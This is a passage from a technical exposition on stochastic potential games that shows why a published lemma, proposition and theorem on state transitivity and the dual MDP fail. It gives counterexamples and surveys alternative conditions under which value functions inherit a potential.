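Mguni and colleagues try to extend the condition to more games in their Lemma B. According to the lemma, state transitivity holds whenever rewards have the form

R_i(s, a) = g(s, a) + k(s) h_i(a)

where k(s) is never 0. This is false as stated. The gap between two players' rewards is k(s) [h_i(a) − h_j(a)], which usually changes with the state unless k is constant. To prove the lemma, Mguni and colleagues divide all rewards in state s by k(s). The new rewards are g(s, a)/k(s) + h_i(a), which do satisfy the condition, but they belong to a different game.

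Dividing by a positive k(s) is harmless in a one-shot game because it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. In a stochastic game, it also changes the relative weight of rewards in different states. Suppose a boat earns s × a_i, where the stock s is 10 or 1 and the boat's effort a_i is 1 or 2. If either boat makes an effort of 2, the stock falls to 1 permanently. Let γ be 0.9, and let the other boat always make an effort of 1 while the stock is high. If the first boat also keeps its effort at 1, it earns 10 per step, worth 100 in total. If it switches to 2, it earns 20 immediately and at most 2 per step afterwards, worth at most 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38, so it should keep its effort at 1 to preserve the stock.

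These rewards have the form in Lemma B, with g = 0, k(s) = s and h_i(a) = a_i. After the division, the boat earns a_i regardless of the stock. An effort of 1 is now worth 10 in total and an effort of 2 is worth 20, so the boat should exhaust the stock at once. An equilibrium of the rescaled game therefore need not be an equilibrium of the original. The lemma also allows k(s) to be negative, and dividing by a negative k(s) reverses the ranking of actions within a state.

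### The dual MDP and the theorem

Suppose a game does satisfy both conditions. Its dual MDP puts one decision-maker in charge of all the actions, with φ as the reward and everything else unchanged. The value function of this MDP is the discounted potential

B(s; π) = E[ φ(s_0, a_0) + γ φ(s_1, a_1) + γ² φ(s_2, a_2) + … | s_0 = s ]

which Mguni and colleagues call the dynamic potential function. State transitivity makes φ unique up to a single constant. Adding c to φ adds c / (1 − γ) to B for every policy and starting state, so it does not affect which policy is best.

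The standard method for solving such an MDP is value iteration. It starts from any bounded function f of the state and repeatedly replaces f(s) with

max_a [ φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′) ]

until the values settle at the highest B attainable from each state. Theorem 1 of Mguni and colleagues claims that the game has a Nash equilibrium in deterministic policies and that this procedure finds it. In other words, a joint policy that is optimal in the dual MDP is an equilibrium of the original game.

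The theorem rests on Proposition 4, which claims that a player's value and B change together:

V_i(s; π_i, π_-i) − V_i(s; π_i′, π_-i) = B(s; π_i, π_-i) − B(s; π_i′, π_-i)

If this were true, every state-transitive SPG would be a Markov potential game (MPG) with potential B. Theorem 1 would follow immediately, because a finite dual MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, and a joint policy that maximises the potential of an MPG is an equilibrium.

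Reducing the game to a dual MDP would greatly simplify the search for an equilibrium. Stochastic games generally have no single function to maximise, but an MDP does, and known methods solve it in time polynomial in the size of its reward and transition tables. Mguni concluded that computing deterministic equilibria of stochastic potential games is P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. The tables still grow quickly with the number of players. With ten players and two actions each, the decision-maker in the dual MDP chooses among 1,024 joint actions in every state.

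Proposition 4 would also help independent learners. Each player could ignore the dual MDP and try to raise its own value, and any improvement it made alone would raise B by the same amount. Players who improved their policies one at a time would then keep raising B, as they raise φ in a one-shot potential game. Mguni and colleagues go further in their abstract, claiming that independent agents using their method need only polynomial time.

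### The proof by induction

Mguni and colleagues first prove Proposition 4 for games that end after a fixed number of steps, then let the number of steps grow. Let V_i^k and B^k be the value and the discounted potential when k more rewards follow the current one. Suppose player i switches from π_i to π_i′ while the others keep their policies. Let π and π′ be the joint policies before and after the switch, and let P_π(s′ | s) be the probability of moving from s to s′ under π.

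The base case has one reward left after the current one, so

V_i^1(s; π) = R_i(s; π) + γ Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) R_i(s′; π)

where R_i(s; π) is player i's expected reward in state s. When player i switches policy, its current reward changes by as much as the expected φ in state s. This holds because the others choose their actions in s with the same probabilities as before, which leaves the expected dummy term unchanged. For the final reward, Mguni and colleagues substitute φ + F_i for R_i. The φ parts provide the remaining part of the change in B^1. The dummy terms contribute γ times

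Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) F_i − Σ_s′ P_π′(s′ | s) F_i

which would have to be 0. They argue that it is, because F_i does not depend on the state. One can then take it outside both sums, and the probabilities in each sum add up to 1.

For the inductive step, assume that the proposition holds when k rewards follow the current one. Player i's value then differs from B^k by an amount that player i's policy cannot change. This amount is G_i^k(s), the expected discounted sum of player i's dummy terms from state s. With one more step at the front,

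V_i^{k+1}(s; π) = R_i(s; π) + γ Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) [ B^k(s′; π) + G_i^k(s′) ]

The current reward again changes by as much as φ, and together with the B^k part this gives the change in B^{k+1}. What remains is

γ Σ_s′ [ P_π(s′ | s) − P_π′(s′ | s) ] G_i^k(s′)

Mguni and colleagues reason that F_i is the same in every state, so G_i^k must be too, and they write that "from now on we drop the dependence on s". If G_i^k is constant, the remaining term is again 0, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

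The proof uses discounting to extend the result to an infinite horizon. Suppose that in the infinite game the change in value and the change in B differed by some c other than 0. Steps after T′ can contribute at most 2γ^T′ (‖V_i‖ + ‖B‖) to this difference, where ‖·‖ is the largest absolute value of a function. For a large enough T′, this is less than half of |c|, so the two changes would still differ by more than |c|/2 in the game that stops at T′, which contradicts the result for finite games. For example, if rewards and φ are at most 1 in size, γ is 0.9 and c is 0.1, 64 steps are enough. This part of the proof is sound, so the proposition would hold for infinite games if it held for finite ones.

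### The failing step

The mistake is the claim that G_i^k is the same in every state. The function F_i(a_-i) does not contain the state, but the actions a_-i depend on it, because the other players' policies respond to the state. In state s′ the expected dummy term is

F̄_i(s′) = Σ π_-i(a_-i | s′) F_i(a_-i)

where the sum runs over the others' joint actions. If the others act differently in different states, F̄_i generally differs between states too. G_i^k is the expected discounted sum of these terms along the path of the game, so it generally depends on where the game starts. The remaining term in the inductive step is then not 0 in general, because a change in player i's policy can make states with a high G_i^k more likely.

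The same error occurs in the base case, where the formulas make it easier to see. Mguni and colleagues draw the others' final actions from π_-i(· | s_{T−1}), their policies in the second-to-last state, although the players choose those actions in the last state, s_T. In effect, the others commit to their final actions before they see where the game has gone. Mguni's preprint has the same slip in its version of the proof with finite sums, where a single joint action both moves the game and determines the reward in the next state. With the correct probabilities π_-i(· | s_T), the dummy terms leave behind

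γ Σ_s′ [ P_π(s′ | s) − P_π′(s′ | s) ] F̄_i(s′)

A prisoner's dilemma shows how large this can be. The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other. The dummy term is 3 if the other player cooperates and −2 if it defects. The game has two states with the same payoffs, so it is state transitive. Player 1's cooperation leads to state 0 and its defection to state 1, and player 2 cooperates in state 0 and defects in state 1. Play starts in state 0 with two rounds to go, and γ is 0.9. If player 1 cooperates twice, its value is 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 and the discounted potential B is 0. If it defects twice, its value is 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 and B is 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. Switching to defection raises player 1's value by 0.2 but B by 4.7. The difference of −4.5 is the term that Mguni and colleagues set to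 0, and it equals the discounted change in the dummy term, 0.9 × (−2 − 3).

In the infinite game, the correct relation is

V_i(s; π) = B(s; π) + G_i(s; π)

where G_i(s; π) is the expected discounted sum of F̄_i over the states that the game visits. Proposition 4 holds exactly when no player can change its own G_i by changing its policy, and state transitivity does not guarantee this. Player i cannot affect its dummy term in the current step, but it can steer the game towards states where the others behave in ways that benefit it. The others' policies thus turn a term that does not mention the state into a reward for being in particular states.

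The induction would be correct if the other players' policies did not depend on the state. F̄_i would then be the same in every state and would cancel, as it does under open-loop play. Mguni's preprint notes that stochastic games are harder than open-loop ones because policies must depend on the state, but the proof omits that dependence at this step. Theorem 1 needs state-dependent policies, since the best joint policy in the dual MDP usually prescribes different actions in different states.

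When a joint policy maximises B, no player can raise B by deviating alone, but a player may still be able to raise G_i by more than B falls. The argument from Proposition 4 to Theorem 1 therefore also fails. *Beyond Theorems* (Fardno and Zahedi, 2024) gives a counterexample to the theorem itself, a state-transitive game in which the optimal policy of the dual MDP is not an equilibrium.

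## Counterexamples to the inheritance claim

In Proposition 4, Mguni and colleagues claim that players' values always change together with the discounted potential B in a state-transitive stochastic potential game (SPG). In Theorem 1, they claim that an optimal policy of the dual MDP is always a Nash equilibrium. Both claims are false, though the faulty induction step alone does not show this. A game can violate Proposition 4 while its dual MDP still leads to an equilibrium, so it is worth checking each counterexample against both claims.

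### A game in which the dual MDP gives the wrong answer

Fardno and Zahedi posted their counterexample to Theorem 1, a game with two players, in May 2024. The state s and the actions a_1 and a_2 are numbers from 0 to 1. Player 1's action becomes the next state, so player 1 alone decides where the game goes. The rewards are

R_2(s, a) = s − (s − a_2)²

R_1(s, a) = s − (s − a_2)² − 4 / (2 − a_2)

In each state, player 2 earns the most by choosing the action equal to the state. Player 1 receives the same reward minus an amount that depends on player 2's action, which is 2 when a_2 = 0 and 4 when a_2 = 1.

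The function φ = s − (s − a_2)² is a stage-wise potential. Player 1's action affects neither R_1 nor φ, and R_2 equals φ, so a change in player 2's action alters both equally. The dummy terms are 0 for player 2 and −4 / (2 − a_2) for player 1. Neither depends on the state, so the game is state transitive. Fardno and Zahedi check the technical assumptions behind Theorem 1, which require rewards to be bounded and smooth.

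In the dual MDP, setting a_2 = s removes the squared penalty and leaves a reward of s, so the best plan is to move to the highest state and stay there. The only optimal policy is therefore a_1 = 1 and a_2 = s in every state.

Player 1 would not follow this plan. If player 2 plays a_2 = s, player 1 receives s − 4 / (2 − s), which is −2 in state 0 and −3 in state 1. The derivative of this payoff is 1 − 4 / (2 − s)², which is 0 at s = 0 and negative for every higher s. Player 1's payoff is therefore highest in state 0, so player 1 does best to choose a_1 = 0 in every state.

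The argument works for any positive discount factor. If γ = 0.9 and play starts in state 1, player 1's value at the dual optimum is −3 × 10 = −30. Switching to a_1 = 0 gives −3 + 0.9 × (−20) = −21, a gain of 9. The switch also lowers B by 9, from 10 to 1.

The game has a unique equilibrium, in which player 1 always chooses 0 and player 2 matches the state. Player 2's action never affects the next state, so matching the state is its only best policy whatever player 1 does, and always choosing 0 is player 1's only best reply. The equilibrium therefore leads to state 0, whereas the optimal policy of the dual MDP leads to state 1.

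### The same failure with two states

The failure also occurs in a smaller game, made up for illustration. The state s is 0 or 1, each player i chooses an action a_i of 0 or 1, and the next state is again a_1. The potential φ is 0.5s, plus 1 if a_2 = s. Player 2 receives φ and player 1 receives φ − a_2. The dummy term −a_2 does not depend on the state, so both conditions hold.

If player 2 matches the state, φ is 1 in state 0 and 1.5 in state 1, while player 1 receives 1 in state 0 and 0.5 in state 1. The dual MDP's reward is therefore higher in state 1, but player 1's is higher in state 0. With γ = 0.9 and a start in state 1, the dual optimum (a_1 = 1, a_2 = s) gives V_1 = 5 and B = 15. If player 1 switches to a_1 = 0, it receives 0.5 once and 1 per step afterwards, so V_1 = 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, while B = 1.5 + 9 = 10.5. The switch raises V_1 by 4.5 and lowers B by 4.5.

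The closed-path test shows that no function other than B can serve as a potential for the values either. Player 2 can match the state or always play a_2 = 1, and the path starts at the dual optimum in state 1.

| Move | Mover's value before | Mover's value after | Change | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 switches to a_1 = 0 | 5 | 9.5 | +4.5 | −4.5 |
| Player 2 switches to always a_2 = 1 | 10.5 | 1.5 | −9 | −9 |
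| Player 1 switches back to a_1 = 1 | −8.5 | 5 | +13.5 | +13.5 |
| Player 2 switches back to a_2 = s | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | +9 | 0 |

In a Markov potential game (MPG), the movers' changes would sum to 0, so this game is not an MPG.

In the table, the changes in value and in B differ only on the first move, when player 2's action depends on the state. Player 1's dummy term is then −1 at every step if it stays in state 1, but only once if it moves to state 0. Its discounted dummy terms rise from −10 to −1, and this difference of 9 is the sum in the table. On the third move, player 2 plays 1 in both states, so player 1's dummy term is the same wherever it goes, and its value changes by exactly as much as B.

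### Prisoner's dilemmas with a memory

The prisoner's dilemma is a more familiar example. Suppose two players repeat it with γ = 0.9 and the state is the pair of actions from the previous round, so that a memoryless policy can react to the other player's last action. The payoffs are the same in every state, so the game is state transitive. As in the one-shot game, φ is 0 when neither player defects, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect.

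Suppose also that both players have just cooperated and that player 2 plays tit-for-tat, repeating player 1's last action. If player 1 always cooperates, it receives 3 per round and φ stays at 0, so V_1 = 30 and B = 0. If it always defects, it receives 5 once and then 1 per round, so V_1 = 5 + 9 = 14, while φ is 2 once and then 3 per round, so B = 2 + 27 = 29. Switching from cooperation to defection lowers player 1's value by 16 and raises B by 29.

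B therefore changes in the wrong direction. It omits the effect of player 2's retaliation on player 1's dummy term, which falls from 3 to −2 in every round after the first. The discounted loss is 45, which accounts for the whole difference between −16 and +29.

The dual-MDP method still finds an equilibrium in this game. Mutual defection gives the highest φ in every state, so the dual MDP's optimal policy is for both players to always defect. This is an equilibrium because a player gains nothing by cooperating with someone who always defects. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is therefore a counterexample to Proposition 4 but not to Theorem 1.

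Zhang, Ren and Li analyse a similar game in an appendix to *Gradient play in stochastic games*. Each player receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator −3. The two states are a noisy signal of the last round. After mutual cooperation the next state is 1 with probability 1 − ε, and after any other outcome it is 1 with probability ε. The rewards again do not depend on the state, so the game is directly relevant to the inheritance claim.

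Their closed path uses three policies: always defect, always cooperate, and conditional cooperation, which means cooperating in state 1 and defecting in state 2. They set ε = 0 and start in state 1. With γ = 0.9, the path runs as follows:

- Player 1 always defects against a conditional cooperator. It switches to conditional cooperation and gains 8, from −18 to −10.
- Player 2 switches from conditional to unconditional cooperation. Both players were already cooperating in every round, so its value stays at −10.
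- Player 1 goes back to always defecting and gains 10, from −10 to 0.
- Player 2 goes back to conditional cooperation and gains 9, from −30 to −21.

The four changes sum to 27, so the game has no potential for its values. The second change is 0 and the first is positive only if γ is above 1/2, although Zhang, Ren and Li write that all four are positive. Their conclusion still holds, because the sum is 3γ / (1 − γ), which is positive for every γ above 0.

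Zhang, Ren and Li use the game to prove that three conditions on rewards do not make a stochastic game an MPG. One of the three is equivalent to a stage-wise potential combined with state transitivity. In a footnote, they say the game satisfies the conditions of Mguni's 2020 preprint and that some of the preprint's propositions "would need more consideration".

The game of Zhang, Ren and Li also contradicts Mguni and colleagues' statement that every equilibrium is a local optimum of B. They cite their Proposition 5, which covers only the converse, that a maximum of B is an equilibrium. In this game, φ can be the number of players who defect. If ε = 0 and γ is above 1/2, conditional cooperation by both players is an equilibrium. From state 1, both players then cooperate forever and B is 0, its lowest possible value. B rises if either player defects with even a small probability, so this equilibrium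 is not a local maximum of B.

### Hiding any one-shot game in a state-transitive game

The two games in which the dual MDP fails still have a deterministic equilibrium. State transitivity does not guarantee one, as another made-up game shows. It adds a third player, the reporter, to any one-shot game between two players, A and B, with payoffs u_A and u_B.

The stochastic game has a starting state and one other state for each joint action of A and B. From the starting state, play moves to the state for the joint action that A and B choose, and then always returns to the start. At every step, the reporter names a state and receives φ, which is 1 if that state is the current one and 0 otherwise. If the reporter names the starting state, A and B each receive φ as well. If the reporter names the state for a joint action, A receives φ + u_A and B receives φ + u_B, where u_A and u_B are their payoffs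 for that joint action.

Both conditions hold. The actions of A and B never affect immediate rewards, and the reporter's reward is φ itself, so φ is a stage-wise potential. The dummy terms of A and B depend only on what the reporter names and contain no state. The reporter cannot influence where the game goes, so its only best policy is to name the current state correctly. Given this policy, player A's value from the start is

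V_A = (1 + γ + γ u_A) / (1 − γ²)

where u_A is now its expected payoff in the one-shot game. Player B's value has the same form. Each of them therefore wants to maximise its one-shot payoff, and the equilibria of the stochastic game match those of the one-shot game exactly.

If the one-shot game is matching pennies, the stochastic game has no deterministic equilibrium either, and A and B can cycle forever if they take turns improving their policies. The dual MDP does not help, because their conflict is entirely in the dummy terms. The value of φ is the same whatever they do, so every choice they make is optimal in the dual MDP.

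Theorem 1 is about continuous states and actions, but a continuous game can fail in the same way. Let the next state be |a_1 − a_2|, with all states and actions between 0 and 1. Player 3 receives φ = −(s − a_3)², player 1 receives φ − a_3 and player 2 receives φ + a_3. Player 3 sets a_3 = s, which leaves player 1 with −s and player 2 with s. Player 1 can copy any deterministic policy of player 2 and keep the next state at 0, while player 2 can respond to any deterministic policy of player 1 by keeping the next state at 1/2 or higher, so the game has no equilibrium in deterministic policies. It does have an equilibrium in which player 1 always plays 1/2 and player 2 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability.

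The reporter game also bears on how long it takes to find an equilibrium. Mguni and colleagues claim that their method runs in polynomial time, and describe finding equilibria in general one-shot games as intractable. The reporter construction turns any two-player one-shot game into a state-transitive SPG whose reward and transition tables are only polynomially larger. A polynomial-time method for all state-transitive SPGs would therefore also solve every two-player one-shot game in polynomial time.

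### What the counterexamples leave standing

The counterexamples refute Proposition 4 and both parts of Theorem 1. A deterministic equilibrium need not exist, and when one does, solving the dual MDP need not produce it. Mguni and colleagues rely on Theorem 1 when they say that their Q-learning method converges to an equilibrium, so that guarantee has no valid proof. Mguni's argument that deterministic equilibria are easy to compute also depends on reducing the game to the dual MDP.

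Some later work does not take this into account. Liu and colleagues include state transitivity in their list of sufficient conditions without mentioning any counterexample there.

The counterexamples leave open the possibility that independent learning succeeds in these games. In the two-state game, the only equilibrium is for player 1 to choose 0 and player 2 to match the state, and independent learners may well find it. Matching the state earns player 2 one more than the alternative in every state, whatever player 1 does. Once player 2 has learned this, player 1 faces an ordinary two-state MDP, and the learners would then reach the equilibrium that the dual MDP misses.

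Zhang, Ren and Li also prove that, even in games without a potential, gradient play that starts close enough to a strict equilibrium reaches it in a finite number of steps. In gradient play, all players repeatedly adjust their own action probabilities in the direction that raises their own value. An equilibrium is strict if each player's policy is the only best response to the other players' policies.

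One experiment used a prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.95, where conditional cooperation by both players is a strict equilibrium. At the start, both players defected in state 2 and cooperated in state 1 with a random probability between 0.6 and 1. The players reached the cooperative equilibrium in about 48% of trials when ε was 0.1, 66% when it was 0.05 and 77% when it was 0.01. These trials used exact gradients, which real learners must estimate from experience, and started with players who were already inclined to cooperate. Under these conditions, many pairs of independent learners settled on an equilibrium that the dual MDP would never select.

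## When value functions do inherit the potential

In every stochastic potential game (SPG), V_i = B + G_i, where B is the discounted potential for a given stage-wise potential φ and G_i is the expected discounted sum of player i's dummy terms. When player i alone switches policy, V_i and B therefore change by the same amount exactly when G_i does not change. So B is a potential for the values if and only if no player can change its own G_i by changing its own policy.

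One can test the principle one action at a time. With the others' policies fixed, G_i is the value function of a Markov decision process (MDP) in which player i's reward is the expected dummy term. Player i cannot change G_i exactly when, in every state, all its actions lead to the same expected G_i at the next step. The two-state counterexample fails this test because, at the optimum of its dual MDP, player 1's G is −10 from state 1 and −9 from state 0, and player 1's action determines the next state.

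The principle has to hold for only one choice of φ. For example, suppose every player receives c(s). If we take φ = 0, the dummy terms are c(s) and players can change the sum of these terms, but if we take φ = c(s), the dummy terms vanish. More generally, V_i and G_i differ by the same B for every player, so the values have a potential Φ if and only if the functions G_i have the potential Φ − B.

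### Identical rewards up to constants

The simplest way to satisfy the principle is to give every player the same reward plus a constant:

R_i(s, a) = φ(s, a) + c_i

Then G_i = c_i / (1 − γ), which no player can change. An example is a team whose members share a bonus but have different fixed salaries. The constants must be the same in every state. They vary in the game where A and B want opposite states, so each player tries to move the game to the state they prefer.

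If each player i instead receives w_i φ with w_i > 0, then V_i = w_i B, so the game is a weighted Markov potential game (MPG) for any transitions. In both cases, however, all players agree on which joint policies are better, which removes most of the conflict that potential games can model.

No weaker condition on rewards alone guarantees an MPG for every transition rule. Suppose that an SPG has at least three states, at least two actions per player and γ above 0, and that it remains an MPG however we choose the transitions. Pick two players i and j and three states s, x and y. From s, let play move to x if i and j choose matching actions and to y otherwise, and then stay there forever.

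In an MPG, V_i − V_j is the sum of a part that player i's policy does not affect and a part that player j's policy does not affect. So if we add V_i − V_j over the two matching cases and subtract it for the two non-matching cases, the result is 0. The immediate rewards in s cancel for the same reason, which leaves 2γ / (1 − γ) times the difference between the gap R_i − R_j in x and the gap in y. The gap is therefore the same in x and y, whatever the players do in each. Since the players and states were arbitrary, every gap is constant, and the rewards are identical up to constants.

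State transitivity is weaker than this, because it allows the gap to differ between joint actions.

### Transitions that no action affects

Condition C1 of Leonardos and colleagues is that the players' actions do not affect the probabilities of the next state. The players therefore cannot change how likely the game is to be in each state at each step. Since the others' policies fix the expected dummy term in every state, player i cannot change G_i. An example is a road network in changing weather, where each state is a congestion game with its own delays. The dummy terms can vary freely with the weather and with the other drivers' routes.

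C1 removes any reason to plan ahead. Let d(s, s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when play starts in s. No policy affects d, so

V_i(s; π) = Σ_s′ d(s, s′) R_i(s′; π)

A joint policy is then a Nash equilibrium exactly when it prescribes, in every state, an equilibrium of that state's one-shot game. Mguni and colleagues are right that C1 reduces the game to a weighted sum of one-shot games.

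C1 also rules out retaliation between players with memoryless policies, because the state cannot record their past actions. Suppose two such players repeat a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs double when it rains. They can react only to the weather, so always defecting is the only equilibrium, however patient they are. When the state records the last round, conditional cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

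### Dummy terms with a fixed discounted sum

The second condition, C2, allows actions to affect transitions. It requires that, within each state, all entries of the gradient of G_i with respect to player i's action probabilities be equal. When player i changes its policy, its probabilities in each state still sum to 1, so the changes sum to 0. By the mean value theorem, the change in G_i is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the corresponding gradient entry at some policy in between. Because the entries for each state are equal, this sum is 0 and G_i does not change.

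Leonardos and colleagues write the common entry as a constant c_s, as if it depended only on the state s. Read literally, this would exclude even a nonzero constant dummy term, because the gradient also depends on how often play reaches s from the starting state. The proof requires only that the entries for each state are equal.

Conversely, if player i cannot change G_i, shifting probability between actions has no effect on it, so the gradient entries must be equal. C2 is therefore the general principle written in terms of derivatives. As Leonardos and colleagues note, C1 is a special case of C2.

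C2 can hold even when the dummy terms differ between states. Suppose two partners run a shop whose daily profit depends only on its state, which their actions change. Partner 1 receives each day's profit that day. Partner 2 receives the same amount a day later, multiplied by 1/γ as interest. If φ is the day's profit, partner 1 has no dummy term, and partner 2's is yesterday's profit times 1/γ minus today's profit. This term varies from day to day, but each day's profit cancels in the discounted sum because it is added once and subtracted once. Only the payment for the day before the start remains, which no policy can change.

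The principle also applies to each player separately, so a player who cannot influence the state can have any dummy term. Suppose player 1 alone controls the transitions and receives φ. Player 2 can then receive φ + F_2(s, a_1) for any function F_2, and B is still a potential. In Fardno and Zahedi's counterexample, by contrast, the player who controls the state is the one with a dummy term.

### Separate local states

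The conditions so far place no limits on what the players observe. A third approach gives each player a local state and a policy that reads nothing else. It has three requirements:

- The state is a list (s_1, …, s_n), and only s_i and a_i affect the probabilities of player i's next local state.
- Player i's policy depends only on s_i.
- When player i's action, its local state or both change, and everything else stays the same, φ changes by as much as player i's reward.

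The third requirement is that the dummy term be a function F_i(s_-i, a_-i) of the other players' local states and actions. This is stronger than the SPG condition, which compares only actions. Under the first two requirements, player i has no influence on how those states and actions evolve, and so cannot change G_i. The battery-powered transmitters of Valcarcel Macua and colleagues are an example.

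*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends this setting to players who receive only noisy observations of their own local states. Each player may base its actions on its past observations and actions. The argument still works because the others' histories also develop without player i's influence. Full histories grow too long to learn from, so each player uses a window of recent steps, on the assumption that the effect of older information fades exponentially. The players learn without communicating, and the amount of data they need does not grow exponentially with the number of players.

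Mguni objected that, with local policies, no player can respond to another's situation. An equilibrium is also weaker here because it rules out only gains from switching to other local policies. A player that could see the others' states might do better by using them. Player i also does not face an ordinary MDP in its own local state, because the others' hidden states change over time and its expected rewards change with them. Its best policy may therefore depend on the time step, which Jordan and Kamgarpour allow.

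According to Liu and colleagues, Brock and co-authors (2025) allow players' local states to overlap, provided that a player's own local state and action do not affect how the others' states evolve as a group.

Another option is to stop policies from responding to a shared state. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues illustrate this with the "great fish war", a model that Levhari and Mirman proposed in 1980. Several countries fish one stock x. Country k earns the logarithm of its catch, and the stock left after fishing, raised to a power κ below 1, becomes the next stock. If country k always takes a fixed fraction w_k of the stock, its reward is

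log x + log w_k

The common part is φ = log x + Σ_j log w_j, and the dummy term is minus the sum of log w_j over the other countries. Because the fractions never change, country k cannot affect this term, although every country's catch affects the stock. If we treat the fractions as actions, the game is state transitive. The induction of Mguni and colleagues is then valid because no policy responds to the state, but it would fail if countries could vary their fractions with the stock.

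Maximising B gives the equilibrium fraction

w_k = (1 − κγ) / (κγ + N(1 − κγ))

for each of N countries. With two countries and κγ = 0.8, each takes 1/6 of the stock per step. This remains an equilibrium if countries may use any policy, because the best reply to fixed fractions is itself a fixed fraction. The countries' total value would be highest if each took only 1/10, so the maximum of the potential again differs from the best outcome for the group.

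### Coordination Navigation

Coordination Navigation, the main worked example of Mguni and colleagues, is not state transitive because each player's distance cost depends on its own position. The potential they give for the game is also faulty. Its position x and action a have no player index, so it has the form of one player's reward rather than a function of all players' positions and actions.

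A valid stage-wise potential includes each player's distance and action costs once and the collision penalty for each pair of players once. Apart from the overall factor of 1/2, it is

φ = −α Σ_i ‖x_i − x*‖² − β Σ_{i<j} 1/√(‖x_i − x_j‖² + ε) − Σ_i cost(a_i)

If player i changes its position or action, φ changes by the same amount as player i's reward, because the rest of φ involves only the other players. This meets the third requirement for separate local states. B is therefore a potential for the values if each player's action moves only that player and each player's policy depends only on that player's own position.

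Under these restrictions, players can avoid collisions by learning to take different routes, but they cannot see one another and step aside. If they can see one another, the potential disappears. Suppose two players move on a line with the target at 0, and let α = β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Movement is free, and ε is negligible. At each step player 1 can go to 0 or 1, and player 2 to 0 or 2. Play starts with player 1 at 0 and player 2 at 2. Player 2 can use an attentive policy, which goes to the target if player 1 is at 1 and to position 2 if player 1 is at the target. The following closed path starts with player 1 always going to 1 and player 2 being attentive:

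- Player 1 switches to always staying at the target and gains 13.5. Player 2 keeps its distance.
- Player 2 switches to always going to 2. It was already there at every step, so its value does not change.
- Player 1 goes back to always going to 1 and loses 13.5.
- Player 2 becomes attentive again, moves to the free target and gains 32.4.

The changes sum to 32.4 instead of 0, so no function is a potential for the values. Player 1 pushes an attentive player 2 away from the target by occupying it. B includes player 2's extra distance cost, but player 1's value does not. The players in Mguni and colleagues' experiments observe one another's relative positions, so separate local states do not justify a potential there either.

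The example also contradicts Jordan and Kamgarpour's statement that separate transitions and their condition on φ imply a potential for all policies that use the joint state. This game satisfies both conditions but has no such potential. Their setting has a fixed number of steps and no discounting, but the same path then sums to 4 over three steps. The implication does hold for policies that use only local information, which are the policies their algorithm learns.

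### Large populations

Liu and colleagues study games with so many identical travellers that no single one noticeably affects the rest. They describe the population by x_t(s, a), the share of travellers who are in state s and take action a at time t. Rewards and transition probabilities may depend on these shares. A potential is a function Φ of the shares whose derivative with respect to x_t(s, a) equals the long-run return from taking action a in state s at time t, discounted back to the start.

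Their first condition applies to rewards. An extra traveller who takes action a in state s must change the reward for action a′ in state s′ by as much as an extra traveller who takes a′ in s′ changes the reward for a in s. This gives a potential φ(x_t) at each time step. The second condition applies to transitions:

Σ x_t(s″, a″) ∂P(s′ | s″, a″, x_t) / ∂x_t(s, a) = 0

where the sum runs over all states s″ and actions a″. Under both conditions, the discounted sum of φ(x_t) is a potential for the whole game.

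The chain rule shows why the second condition matters. Extra travellers taking action a in state s can change the number who arrive in s′ by going there themselves and by changing other travellers' chances of doing so. Only the first effect is part of the extra travellers' own return, so the second must be zero. An additional traveller must therefore raise the expected number of arrivals in each state by exactly its own chance of arriving there.

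Ordinary route choice satisfies the second condition, because the road a driver takes determines the next junction regardless of traffic. Liu and colleagues compare this case with C1, but it is closer to separate local states, since drivers control where they go. Ride-hailing can violate the condition. If 20 drivers compete for 10 passengers in a district, an extra driver has nearly an even chance of finding a passenger, but the number of drivers who find one stays at 10. Liu and colleagues say the reward condition often holds in transport while the transition condition generally does not, and they then settle for an approximate equilibrium.

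### Symmetric second derivatives

All the conditions so far restrict the structure of the game. One can also look for a potential directly in the value functions. In a one-shot game with continuous actions and smooth payoffs, a potential exists if and only if

∂²u_i / ∂a_i ∂a_j = ∂²u_j / ∂a_i ∂a_j

for every pair of players. This is the closed-path test for very small steps. Guo and co-authors (2025), as Liu and colleagues describe their work, apply the same symmetry to the value functions of a dynamic game. This condition belongs to their theory of α-potential games, in which a potential may be only approximate.

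The battle of the sexes game, in which play continues only if both players choose action 0, shows how the test works. Let p and q be the probabilities that A and B choose action 0. At p = q = 0, the second derivatives with respect to p and q are

12 + γ for V_A and 12 + 4γ for V_B

They are equal if γ = 0, but with γ = 0.9 they are 12.9 and 15.6, which confirms that the game has no exact potential. Failing the test at one point rules out a potential, but establishing one requires passing it at every joint policy. Liu and colleagues object that the condition is difficult to verify because value functions are defined recursively, and that the resulting potential has no closed form that is easy to use in applications.

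### Are the conditions too restrictive?

Mguni and colleagues argue that C1 and C2 impose heavy restrictions that their own approach avoids. The criticism of C1 is fair. Leonardos and colleagues themselves call conditions of this kind restrictive because they exclude simple coordination games such as the battle of the sexes.

Among state-transitive games, C2 excludes exactly those for which Proposition 4 is false, so the criticism of C2 is mistaken. State transitivity itself excludes games in which B is a potential, such as the shop partners' game.

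Mguni and colleagues also wanted a condition that one can check from the rewards without knowing the transitions. The argument with the states s, x and y shows that such a condition can hold only when the players' rewards are identical up to constants.

Because C2 refers to every joint policy, checking it in a general game is hardly easier than checking whether the values have a potential. The special cases are more useful in practice because they depend on facts that a designer usually knows. In a wireless network, for example, an engineer can see from the protocol whether a transmitter's power affects only its own battery and whether it receives any information about the other transmitters. The engineer can even create a potential by withholding that information, but the result is an equilibrium only among transmitters that cannot observe one another's batteries.

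## How independent policy gradient reaches equilibrium

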